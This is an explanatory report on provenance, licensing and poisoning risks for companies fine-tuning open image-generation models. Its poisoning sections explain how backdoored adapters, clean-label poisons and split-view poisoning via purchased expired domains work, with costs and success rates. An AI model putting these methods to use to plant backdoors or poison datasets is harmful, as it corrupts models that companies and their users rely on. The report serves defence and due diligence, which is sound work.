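# Provenance and poisoning risks in fine-tuning open image-generation models

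## How text-to-image models are trained, fine-tuned and poisoned

A text-to-image model is a system of neural networks that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training the model on images paired with captions. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, while others publish them. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, even if the licence restricts their use or the developer doesn't disclose the training data.

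A general model can draw a chair but not the particular chair that a company sells, so companies fine-tune a base model, which means training it further on a smaller set of images. They may also add files that strangers have trained and shared. Every image, dataset and weight file used in this process has a provenance, meaning an origin and history that someone has documented or that an investigator can infer. A company that does not know the provenance of its material does not know whether somebody has altered it to control what the finished model draws.

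### The three networks inside a model

The usual text-to-image design joins three networks and is based on latent diffusion, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*.

The image autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers called the latent, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from it. Developers train the pair by penalising the difference between the original and the reconstruction, as Shirvani (2026) explains in *Image Generation Models*. In Stable Diffusion, the best-known early open model, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a latent of 64 by 64. The remaining work takes place on latents because training on full pixels requires far more computation.

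The text encoder is a language model that turns the prompt into a list of vectors. Early systems used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Newer ones use larger language models, or models that handle both text and images, such as the Qwen3-VL encoder described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026).

The denoising network starts from a latent of random noise and removes the noise over a series of steps, using the text vectors to guide each step. The decoder then turns the clean latent into pixels. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) describes the same three parts in current models, though the denoising network is now usually a transformer instead of the older U-Net that Stable Diffusion used.

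Developers often use pretrained versions of some of these parts. For Stable Diffusion 3, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, trained the denoising network but kept the pretrained text encoders and autoencoder frozen. A single download can therefore contain several separately trained parts, and a developer who documents only the last training run leaves the earlier ones out.

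### Training on captioned images

One training step goes as follows. The software picks a captioned image, encodes it as a latent and mixes in a random amount of noise. The denoising network receives the noisy latent, the noise level and the encoded caption, and it outputs an estimate of the noise. The software compares the estimate with the noise it really added and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Rombach and colleagues write the quantity to be minimised, the denoising loss, essentially like this:

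$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, \tau(y)) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $x$ is a training image, $y$ is its caption, and $t$ is the time step, which sets the amount of noise. The noise $\epsilon$ is drawn from a normal distribution, and $z_t$ is the latent of $x$ with that amount of noise added. The text encoder turns the caption into $\tau(y)$, and the denoising network $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, estimates the noise. The squared double bars denote the sum of squared differences between the true and estimated noise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, captions, noise draws and time steps.

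Many newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.2-klein and Qwen-Image-2.1, use flow matching, a method from Lipman's *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (2022). The network predicts a velocity, the direction from image to noise, whereas under the older loss it predicts the noise. These models mix the clean latent $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$ along a straight line, $(1-\sigma)x_0 + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\sigma$ runs from 0 to 1. The velocity is therefore $\epsilon - x_0$, and generation follows it backwards from noise to image.

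Neither version contains a term for whether a caption is true, and data poisoning exploits this. If photographs of canvas bags are captioned "leather bag", training moves the weights towards drawing canvas when a user asks for leather, by the same process that learns from correct captions.

The captions also have a separate provenance from the images. Human captions in large web datasets tend to name the subject and omit the background, so Esser and colleagues had a vision-language model write half of their captions. A photograph with a fully documented origin may therefore be paired with a caption written by a model.

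### Fine-tuning, adapters and added controls

Fine-tuning usually applies the same loss to fewer images. In full fine-tuning, every weight of the denoising network may change, and the result is saved as a new checkpoint, a file of the model's full weights that is as large as the original. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), the October announcement of an open-weight model with a base version for fine-tuning, gives the image generator's size as 5.6 billion parameters, which take up 11.2 gigabytes at two bytes each. A company that fully fine-tuned a separate copy for each of ten product lines would need to store 112 gigabytes of checkpoints.

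Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) devised it for language models in *LoRA*, and it has since become the common way to customise image models. The method freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and trains only a correction to it, so that the layer computes with

$$W + \alpha BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices and $\alpha$ is a number that sets the strength of the correction. If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns. The rank $r$ is small. The saving follows from the shapes: the full matrix has $m \times n$ entries, while the two thin ones together have $r(m+n)$, the count that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) also gives. With 4,096 rows, 4,096 columns and a rank of 8, the full matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers and the correction 65,536, which is 256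 times fewer. A hundred such layers would make an adapter of about 13 megabytes.

Training starts with $B$ at zero, so an untrained adapter changes nothing. After training, the user can keep the adapter in a separate file and adjust its strength with $\alpha$, typically between 0 and 1. The user can also compute $W + \alpha BA$ once and save the result as a new checkpoint, which runs no slower than the original. A merged checkpoint does not record which part of its weights came from the adapter, but anyone with the exact base can subtract it to recover the change.

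These adapters are small enough to share easily, often 2 to 200 megabytes according to *Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). Users choose them largely by preview pictures, descriptions and ratings. Many adapters come with a word that produces the advertised character or style, which sharing sites list as a "trigger word". These words are harmless, despite sharing a name with the security term.

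*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) teaches a model to depict a specific subject from only three to five photographs, each captioned with a rare identifier and a class noun such as "dog". Fine-tuning links the identifier to that particular dog, while the noun lets the model use what it already encodes about dogs. This training alone would also shift the meaning of "dog" towards that animal and reduce the variety of poses, so the method adds a second loss term, computed on pictures of ordinary dogs that the base model generated beforehand. *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022) introduced textual inversion, a lighter alternative that leaves the image model unchanged and learns only a new pseudo-word in the text encoder's embedding space.

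Personalisation matters for security in two ways. First, when a model is trained on only five images, one bad image makes up a fifth of the dataset. Second, the technique shows that binding an obscure word to chosen content is a normal, useful feature of these models, so an attacker who wants a secret word to produce a particular picture does not need to find a software flaw.

Text alone gives poor control over layout. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduces ControlNet, which adds a second input, an image that fixes the composition (an outline, a depth map or a human pose). ControlNet locks the base model and trains a copy of part of it to read the control image. The connections between the two start at zero, so the combined model behaves exactly like the base at the first training step. *Text2Thermal* (2026) applies the same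 design to thermal images. A downloaded ControlNet adds another set of weights, with its own training data, to trace when establishing provenance.

### Poisoned data, poisoned weights and prompt attacks

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has added or altered. Some attackers try to make the model produce wrong or useless images of a particular concept. Others make it produce something they have chosen, such as a brand's logo.

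A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present. The trigger may be a word, a phrase or an image pattern. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes a backdoored adapter as one that works normally in most cases and produces the attacker's content when the trigger appears in the prompt. Ordinary quality checks are therefore weak evidence of safety, because a tester who does not know the trigger will probably never type it.

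The crudest poison is an image with the wrong caption, which a person can spot by looking at the pair. A clean-label poison is harder to catch because its image and caption still appear to match. The attacker may have changed the pixels too slightly for a viewer to notice, or chosen genuine pairs whose combined effect is harmful.

An attacker can also tamper with the weights instead of the dataset, by training a malicious checkpoint or adapter and offering it for download. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists data poisoning and model poisoning separately under supply-chain attacks. Poisoned data does its damage during the victim's own training run, which the attacker doesn't control, and the bad examples remain in the dataset for a defender to find. An attacker who distributes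 poisoned weights has already run the training and tested the result, and the victim may never receive any of the training images. If a developer unknowingly trains a base model on poisoned web images, the companies that download it are exposed to the data poisoning through the model's weights.

Prompt attacks, in which a user words a request to get forbidden images out of a clean model, are a separate problem from poisoning because they leave the model unchanged. Filters on prompts and outputs are the natural defence against them. These filters may also hide the symptoms of a poisoned model, but they don't remove the planted behaviour from its weights.

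### One retailer's model

A hypothetical homeware retailer wants pictures of its lamps and chairs in furnished rooms. It downloads an open-weight base model and gathers 2,000 product photos, 1,400 from its own studio and 600 from a supplier that also provides captions. A captioning model captions the studio photos. The retailer trains a LoRA on all 2,000 image-caption pairs, then downloads a second adapter that makes pictures look like old film. It merges both into the base model and opens the tool to its customers. Outside material enters this process at five points.

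| Entry point | What comes in | What an attacker could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Denoising network, autoencoder and text encoder, with all their training data | Altered the weights, or poisoned images that the developer collected |
| Supplier's photos | 600 images with captions | Changed pixels or captions, or picked the images to skew a concept |
| Captioning model | Text for 1,400 studio photos | Caused wrong words to appear beside clean pictures |
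| Style adapter | One small file of weight changes | Trained a backdoor into it |
| Customers' prompts | Text typed into the finished tool | Worded a request to get past the rules, or typed the trigger of a backdoor planted earlier |

The retailer knows first-hand the history of only the 1,400 studio photographs. It can at least look through the supplier's 600, but for the style adapter it can examine only the weights and the seller's preview pictures. The base model's training set is far too large to check by eye, even when the developer publishes it.

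The final merge makes any strange output even harder to trace, because the retailer then has only one checkpoint that combines the changes from all these sources. If it had kept the style adapter as a separate file, it could set that adapter's $\alpha$ to zero and see whether the behaviour stops. This is an easy first test, though a clean result proves little when nobody knows which prompt to try.

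### Measuring attacks and detectors

Suppose 20 of the supplier's photos are poisoned. The poison rate is 20 in 2,000, or 1%. That figure can mislead, because if those 20 are the only photos of a particular lamp, everything the model learns about that lamp comes from the attacker.

The attack success rate is the share of test generations in which the attacker's intended output appears. If the retailer generates 200 pictures with the trigger in the prompt and 150 show the planted content, the rate is 75%. Evaluating a backdoor also requires measuring the share of pictures that show the same content when the prompt lacks the trigger. An attacker who wants to stay hidden will try to keep that share close to zero.

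A detector's true positive rate is the share of poisoned items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean items it flags. A detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% would flag 18 of the retailer's 20 poisoned photos and 99 of its 1,980 clean ones, so roughly 85% of its alarms would be false. One employee can check those 117 photos in an afternoon, but at the same false positive rate, a web dataset of a billion pairs would yield about 50 million false alarms.

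CLIP similarity measures how well a caption fits an image. A pretrained image-text model turns each into a vector, and the score measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. Researchers use it to check whether a generated picture follows its prompt, and developers use it to clean datasets. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* describes a pipeline that drops low-scoring pairs before training. Such a filter is suited to finding mislabeled images, such as a lamp captioned "chair", but much less suited to finding clean-label poisons, because their captions match what the pictures show.

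## How open image models reach commercial products

The retailer in the example downloaded its base model. It could instead have paid a developer to run the model, bought a licence to weights that are not free for business use, or started from a version that a stranger had already customised. The choice determines how much of the model the company can examine, how much it has to take on trust, and who decides when the model changes.

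### Renting a model through an API

A company can use an open-weight model without handling the weights. The developer runs the model on its own servers, and the company's software sends prompts and receives pictures through an application programming interface (API). Black Forest Labs charges at least $0.009 for a picture of about one megapixel made with FLUX 3 Image Klein. The price includes full commercial rights to the picture, according to Black Forest Labs' *Can I use the API for a commercial application?* (2026).

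An API customer can examine only its own prompts and the images it receives. It has to trust the developer's account of the training data. Because the developer controls updates, the customer also has to trust that the model has not changed since it was tested. Customising the model does not change this much. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX API Service Terms* allow some customers to fine-tune, but only through an API that the developer controls.

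The hosted version may also differ from the download. The FLUX 3 Image Klein API runs a distilled model, which needs fewer denoising steps than the base model. The API also adds a tool that expands short prompts into detailed descriptions and another that restores the unedited parts of a picture. A company that tests the API and then downloads the base weights has tested a different system from the one it downloaded. The prompt tool may also affect whether a backdoor activates, because rewriting a prompt can remove a trigger the user typed or introduce a new one.

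Envato, which sells subscriptions to stock photos and design templates, is a large adopter of FLUX models. Black Forest Labs, which sells the models, reports in its customer story *How Envato Built Its Creative AI Engine on FLUX* (2026) that Envato's customers have made more than 51 million images with them. It also reports that FLUX has accounted for about a quarter of the platform's image generation since FLUX.2 came out in November 2025. The 51 million is an all-time count while the quarter covers only the later period, so they can't be combined to estimate the total number of images generated on Envato.

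Envato received early access to new models and private endpoints, which suggests that it uses hosted models for at least some of this work. Its software chooses a model for each request, and the customer never sees which one. When a customer complains about a strange picture, Envato can trace it to a model only if it recorded that choice.

Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026) reports that Black Forest Labs names Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft as platforms building on its models. The list doesn't include usage volumes or distinguish companies that call the API from those that run the weights themselves.

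Sometimes a company other than the developer runs the model for customers. Invoke's *Flux [dev] Model Commercial Use Terms* (2025) covered a FLUX model that Invoke licensed from Black Forest Labs and ran on its own platform. Paying customers could fine-tune the model there on their own pictures but could not export the result, although anyone could download the original weights.

### Running freely licensed weights

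Some developers let companies download a model's weights and use them commercially for free. In January 2026, Black Forest Labs released FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, a model of about 4 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence. Black Forest Labs' *Can I run or fine-tune FLUX.2 [klein] locally?* (2026) confirms that commercial users need no approval and pay no fee, and recommends the undistilled base version for fine-tuning.

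A company that holds the weights can examine them directly. It can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes, and compare it with the hash of the official release. It can also run as many test prompts as its budget allows and study the network's internal activity as it generates images. None of these checks reveals which images the developer trained on. A matching hash proves that the company has the developer's file, but that file may itself contain the effects of poisoned data.

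The hash also covers only one file. FLUX 3 Image Klein comes in several lower-precision builds that need less memory, and each has its own weights. A company that scans the full-precision weights but deploys a lower-precision build should test that build too.

The adopter controls updates on this route, because its copy stays the same until it installs another, which protects it from unwanted changes. Beenga, the maker of Beenga Image, keeps its own copy of klein 4B for this reason. Beenga's *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B — pinned mirror* identifies the exact revision and explains that Beenga can rebuild its product if the original disappears or becomes restricted. It also advises other users to prefer the official copy, which will carry any corrections, because a pinned copy doesn't receive them until its owner updates it.

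A planted behaviour is harder to remove once the weights leave the company's servers. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 is now on device* (2026), ASUS has preloaded klein 4B in its MuseTree app on new ProArt laptops since June 2026, and the model runs there without an internet connection. If someone found a planted behaviour in a hosted model, the operator could replace the model on its servers, but a replacement for the laptops would have to reach every machine, including those whose owners chose local software to work offline.

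### What the licences allow

Anyone can download the weights of the models below, although some developers first ask users to accept terms. The right to use the weights commercially varies widely.

| Model | Licence for the weights | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | Apache 2.0 | Free |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B | FLUX Non-Commercial License | Requires a paid licence |
| FLUX.2 [dev], 32 billion parameters | FLUX.2-dev Non-Commercial License | Requires a paid licence |
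| Qwen-Image, first version | Apache 2.0 | Free |
| Z-Image | Apache 2.0 | Free |
| Krea 2 | Krea 2 Community License | Free below $1 million in annual revenue |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Stability AI Community License | Free below $1 million in annual revenue |

The two klein models came out on the same day, and Black Forest Labs (2025) lists them side by side in its code repository. A team that prototypes on the 4B model and switches to the 9B for better pictures moves from a free licence to one that forbids its product. The 9B licence excludes any use that earns revenue or affects end users. It also excludes training other models for commercial use, so a company can't avoid the fee by using klein 9B only to train its own model.

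A licence applies to one release, and the next model in a family may come with different terms, so a company has to check the licence each time it upgrades. FLUX 3 Image Klein has a new licence, the FLUX Kommunity License, and a company that relied on klein 4B's Apache terms cannot carry them over. Alibaba's Qwen team released the weights of the first Qwen-Image in August 2025, but The Decoder's *Qwen-Image-2.0 renders ancient Chinese calligraphy and PowerPoint slides with near-perfect text accuracy* reported that version 2.0 was available only through an API and a demo at launch. Qwen-Image-2.1 is open-weight again.

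The licence can also depend on where a model is downloaded. On its *Qwen-Image* page, NVIDIA offers the Qwen team's model under NVIDIA's own Open Model License. A useful provenance record therefore includes the model's name, the site the file came from and the licence text on the day of download.

Krea's model is free to download, but its licence sets conditions on commercial use. Whether a company needs an enterprise licence depends on its revenue from all sources over the previous twelve months, including that of affiliates under common ownership (Krea, 2026). A furniture chain with $5 million in sales would need one even if its generated pictures earned nothing. Smaller companies may use the model commercially, but they must install filters against prohibited content.

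Krea can also end the licence for any reason on 30 days' notice. A company using the model must then stop and destroy every copy, including its own fine-tuned versions, even though it owns those versions under the same licence. A pinned copy like Beenga's would not help, because the company would have no right to run it. The Apache licence is safer in this respect because its copyright grant is perpetual and irrevocable.

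### Open weights with undisclosed data

A trained model runs without its training images, so a developer can publish the weights and keep the images private. Qwen-Image was released under a permissive licence, but VentureBeat's *Qwen-Image is a powerful open source new AI image generator* called its training data "a tightly guarded secret". A company could modify and resell the model without knowing what it was trained on.

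Krea provides a little more information on its model card, the page that accompanies the download. It describes the data as a mixture of publicly available material, data licensed from other companies and synthetic data, and says it filtered out some harmful and low-quality material. Krea doesn't name the individual sources, so an adopter can't check whether a particular website or supplier contributed images. Some laws now require developers to disclose more, but a summary for regulators is much less detailed than a list of images.

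Developers test their models before release. Krea reports internal and external tests covering sexual content, child safety and other high-risk categories, and Black Forest Labs hired an outside company, Cinder, to evaluate both versions of FLUX 3 Image Klein. These tests measure how a model responds to harmful requests, so they are unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

The legal risk falls largely on the adopter. Krea supplies its model "as is", with no warranty against defects or infringement of anyone's rights. The adopter also agrees to cover Krea's costs if someone sues over the adopter's use of the model. If poisoned training data made the retailer's tool draw a competitor's logo, the retailer would be unlikely to recover its losses from Krea under these terms.

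### Paying for weights and fine-tuning them

Companies that want to run a restricted model on their own servers can buy a commercial licence. In September 2025, a licence for the FLUX [dev] weights cost $999 a month for up to 100,000 images, plus one cent for each further image, according to Black Forest Labs' *Overview & Pricing* (2025). The licence allows fine-tuning and adapters.

Krea charges $1,000 a month for each model, with a limit of 10,000 images, so a company that uses the full allowance pays ten cents an image. Krea recommends training on one checkpoint, Krea 2 Raw, and generating images with another, Krea 2 Turbo. Each needs its own licence, so following this recommendation doubles the price. The plan covers internal and marketing images but excludes client or downstream use, which probably rules out the retailer's customer-facing tool.

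An adapter trained on Raw contains changes calculated for Raw's weights, but the company then adds them to Turbo, which has had further training. The company should test the adapter on Turbo, because its customers will use that combination.

Some weights are available only under contract. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (December 3, 2026) offers companies FLUX weights that they can fine-tune on their own products or visual style and run on their own infrastructure, with help from the developer's engineers. These customers can examine the weights as closely as they could examine a free download. They also know where their own fine-tuning images came from, if they kept records. For the base model's training data, they still depend on what the developer will tell them, although they can ask for more information in the contract.

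The developer can't silently change a file on the customer's server, but the customer needs a FLUX [dev] licence, which renews monthly, for as long as the product runs. The contract may also limit what kind of product the customer can build. Black Forest Labs' *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms*, in the version for customers outside the EU, permit hosting the model only to integrate it into the customer's own application.

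NovelAI, a subscription service for stories and anime pictures, is an early documented case of a company fine-tuning open weights for a product. Its staff described the work in *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (Ossa, Doğan and colleagues, 2024). They started from SDXL, which Stability AI had released in 2023, trained it further on anime images, and changed the noise schedule and what the network learns to predict. NovelAI then sold access to the result as a hosted service, so its subscribers were in the same position as any API customer, even though the model was built on a public download.

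### Community checkpoints and adapters

Many companies and hobbyists start from a model that someone else has already fine-tuned. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing model weights, examined 10,000 image checkpoints in June 2026 and found that over 70% were LoRA-based. Most of these checkpoints are therefore modifications of another model, and that model's history is part of their provenance. The count covers files on the site and doesn't measure how many of them businesses use.

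A company can examine a community file as thoroughly as an official one, but it may have less reason to trust the source. An established developer has a reputation and a legal address, while the uploader of an adapter may be anonymous, may publish nothing about the training images, and could have planted a backdoor. Uploaders also control new versions and can delete old ones, so a company that wants a stable product has to keep its own copy.

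Each fine-tune of a model can add licence terms. Krea 2 Neutrino, a community fine-tune of Krea 2 Turbo, carries Krea's licence and two further restrictions from its uploader: users may not merge the weights with other models or sell them. The retailer merged its style adapter into its base model, which would break the first restriction if the base model were Neutrino. It is unclear whether that restriction is enforceable, because Krea's licence lets users create merged versions and forbids anyone who modifies the model from adding conflicting terms. A small company is unlikely to want to test this in court.

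Krea's licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to put "Krea" at the start of its name and include a notice that they changed the model. If the uploader complies, later users can identify the base model. But the notice does not have to describe the images used in fine-tuning, which are the part of the model's history that the uploader knows best.

### Companies that train their own models

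A company can avoid depending on another developer's base model by training its own on data it has chosen, though few retailers could afford to. Canva, the online design service, introduced its own design model in October 2025. Adobe trains its Firefly image models on licensed material, such as Adobe Stock images, and on works whose copyright has expired. These companies can record each training image from the start, a record that adopters of Krea 2 or Qwen-Image cannot reconstruct for those models.

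A developer that chooses its data source carefully may still not know where everything in it came from. Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that about 5% of the images used to train Adobe's Firefly had come from other AI systems, including Midjourney. Contributors had uploaded them to Adobe Stock, so Adobe had a licence for pictures made by models trained on unknown data.

Black Forest Labs lists Adobe and Canva among the platforms that build on its models. Adobe's Firefly app offers Black Forest Labs' FLUX and other companies' models alongside Adobe's own. A picture made in the app may therefore come from a model that Adobe's assurances about Firefly's training data do not cover. A business that chose Firefly for its licensed data needs to record which model its staff used for each picture.

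## Recording where training images came from

A company that trains or fine-tunes a model can record where each image came from when collecting it. Finding this out later is much harder, because web pages disappear and files lose their metadata as people copy and resize them. Good records also help the company decide which images to remove if a problem emerges. If the retailer's supplier discovers that someone tampered with its archive in March, the retailer can use retrieval dates to find the photos it downloaded after that, instead of rechecking all 600.

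### The record for one image

A useful record has six fields: the source address, the retrieval date, a hash of the file, the licence, the captioner and any later edits.

The source address is the web address or supplier folder that the file came from. It shows where the company got the picture, which may not be where the picture originated. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) notes that the original source of an image is often unknown in the datasets of LAION, a German non-profit that compiles image-text data from the web. The retrieval date matters because the same address can return a different picture a week later. The reliability of both fields depends on the employee or software that filled them in.

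The company should compute the hash as soon as the file arrives, using a secure function such as SHA-256. If a later copy has a different hash, the file has changed, but the hash doesn't show how, since resaving a photo and painting a logo into it both produce a new hash. As with a model file, a matching hash can't show that the original was clean.

The company should save the licence text and the page where it appeared. *Attribution in the Age of AI* (Hardinges and Bejan, 2026) notes that Creative Commons, which publishes widely used free licences, recommends crediting a work by title, author, source and licence. This record proves that somebody offered the picture under that licence, but an uploader can put a free licence on someone else's photograph.

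A dataset's licence is even weaker evidence about the pictures in it. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) released 103.8 million image-text pairs under Apache 2.0. One of their sources is Megalith-10M, a collection of Flickr photos whose MIT licence covers only the metadata. They removed 2.42 million images from stock-photo sites and other blocked domains, but they state that this filtering is not legal clearance.

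The captioner field records the person or model that wrote the caption, including the model's version. Aubin and colleagues used four captioning models because relying on one biases the captions. If one of the four mislabeled brass as "gold", a developer could use this field to find and replace that model's captions. The field doesn't show whether a caption is correct.

The last field lists crops, resizes, colour corrections and other edits, with the file's hash before and after each one. If the hash after one edit differs from the hash before the next, the list is missing a step.

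### Why a list of web addresses is not a fixed dataset

Many large image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, for reasons of copyright and storage, and each user downloads the images separately. Two users who download at different times can therefore end up with different training sets.

Some training images disappear from the web. *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) reports that its researchers could download fewer than 90% of the images in DataComp, a widely used benchmark collection. *Theia* (2026) describes software for rebuilding part of Incidents1M, a collection of disaster and accident photos. The software has to detect partial downloads and web error pages saved under image names. When an address is dead, it tries another from the list until it has 100,000 images, so a second team running it a year later would probably get a different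 set.

An attacker can also replace a picture deliberately. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this split-view poisoning, because the curator who indexed the picture and the user who later downloads it see different content at the same address. The simplest method is to buy a website's domain after its owner stops paying for it, then serve new images at the old addresses. The captions in the published list do not change, so the attacker looks for domains whose captions already suit the purpose.

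LAION-400M lists about 408 million image-text pairs, and 0.71% of its images were on expired domains. An attacker could have bought enough of those domains to control at least 0.05% of the dataset (roughly 200,000 images) for $1,000, or 0.01% (about 40,000 images) for $60. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on its release day 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

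Carlini and colleagues tested whether shares this small are enough to affect a model. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a CLIP-type model on the result. The model gave a chosen image the attacker's label in 60% of cases. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter treat a harmless image as unsafe, succeeded more than 90% of the time. The trained model matches images with text but doesn't generate images, so the experiment can't show how many images an attacker would need to influence a text-to-image model.

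The researchers also bought some of the expired domains to see whether anyone still downloaded from them. Over six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned, though they answered every request with a "not found" message. The attack was therefore cheap and practical in 2023, but the researchers searched two datasets and found no sign that anyone had carried it out.

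### Checking hashes, and the images this costs

A dataset's maintainer can prevent such swaps by publishing a SHA-256 hash of each image alongside its address. The user's software computes the hash of every downloaded file and discards any file whose hash doesn't match the published one.

Requiring each image to match its original hash throws away many harmless pictures, because websites often resize or recompress their images. Carlini and colleagues tested this check on Conceptual Captions 3M, using an original copy from 2018. Of its 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million, a third of the dataset, had the original hash. A perceptual hash, which stays similar when a picture looks similar, would keep more of the harmless pictures, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image whose perceptual hash matches the original's.

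The check also protects only against changes made after the maintainer computed the hash. If an attacker already controls the page when the maintainer indexes it, the published hash will match the poisoned image. Storing a copy has the same limitation. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into about 6.5% of the English Wikipedia articles in a scheduled snapshot by making them just before the software copied each page. The snapshot would keep the edits even if moderators undid them within the hour.

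After a warning from the researchers, the maintainers of six datasets, including four from LAION, added image hashes. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had seen. But the check is optional, and three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. FaceScrub, a face dataset from 2014, did include hashes, but nearly all third-party download programs for it ignored them.

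Some newer datasets avoid the problem by distributing the content itself. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) hosts its own copies of the images, which is possible because its maintainers understand them to be in the public domain. MONET includes a precomputed latent for every image, so a developer whose model uses the same autoencoder can train without visiting the original addresses. This protects against later swaps, but 64.8 million of MONET's images come from LAION and COYO lists. If an address was already serving a poisoned picture when MONET's team downloaded it, every user of MONET now gets that picture.

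### The withdrawal and reissue of LAION-5B

LAION-5B is the best-known dataset that its maintainer had to recall. LAION built it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by extracting image addresses and the alternative text that websites attach to pictures. The resulting list contained 5.86 billion pairs, according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026). Developers used LAION data to train early versions of Stable Diffusion.

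In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,000 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in the dataset, as 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* recounts. The Observatory had validated 1,008 of the links. LAION withdrew the dataset the day the report came out. In its first statement, LAION (2023) stressed that it had published only links, not images. That was accurate, but anyone who had downloaded the linked images to build a training set might now possess illegal files.

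The hashes that LAION had computed in early 2023, in response to the poisoning research, made the clean-up much easier. Child-protection organisations supplied 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and links. LAION (2024) compared its own hashes with these and with a further list from Stanford, and found and removed 2,236 links without anyone having to open a suspect picture. LAION considers this an upper limit on the known material still accessible, because many of the links were probably dead. The method can find only files that someone has already identified.

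LAION reissued LAION-5B on August 30, 2024 as Re-LAION-5B, in two versions. Broader safety filtering removed about 65 million image-text pairs from one and 176 million from the other. Many of the remaining image URLs no longer work, so *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which drew its sample from Re-LAION, had to test each URL first.

The withdrawal didn't delete copies people had already made. LAION offered the new list as a way to clean up those copies. A developer can compare an old copy with the new list and delete whatever isn't on the list. This works only if the developer kept the addresses or hashes with the images.

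Models trained on the old dataset were harder to deal with, because anyone who had downloaded the weights still had them. Stanford recommended that developers stop distributing these models where feasible, and Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

LAION strongly advises against using even its reissued datasets to make products, but the data can still reach products through other datasets. Of the 103.8 million images in MONET, 46.3 million come from LAION, after MONET's team removed 1.29 million that were missing from the stricter reissue. A company that fine-tunes on MONET should therefore record MONET's source datasets as well as its name. Another 13.8 million MONET images were generated by models such as FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, so their provenance includes those models' training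 data.

### Signed image metadata

A company can keep its own record of an image, but it can't observe what happened to the image before it received the file. Content Credentials are meant to supply that earlier history as a signed record. The standard for them comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Sony.

In the C2PA specification's example of a photograph, the camera writes a set of statements, called assertions, which include details of the camera, a thumbnail and a hash of the picture. It lists them in a claim, signs the claim with a private key, and embeds the assertions, claim and signature in the image file as a manifest. If someone edits the photo in a program that supports the standard, the program can add a new manifest that refers to the earlier version. C2PA (2025) requires every manifest to contain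 a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a hash that ties the manifest to the file.

The signature comes from the camera or program, not the photographer. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, explains that a publisher wanting to vouch for a picture adds a separate identity assertion and signs it with its own certificate.

To verify a credential, software recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It then checks the signature against the signer's certificate and confirms that the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. A trusted timestamp helps establish that the certificate was valid when the tool signed the image. The software should also check whether the issuer has since revoked the certificate, for example because someone stole the key.

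Many images lose their credentials before they reach a training set. Screenshots, re-encoding and most upload systems remove them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters posted an AI-generated video with valid credentials, and all eight platforms stripped them. IPTC describes the metadata as "removable by design", because websites often have legitimate reasons to drop it. A publisher can store a copy of the manifest in a database and use an invisible watermark to find it, but watermark detectors sometimes miss a mark or report one that isn't there.

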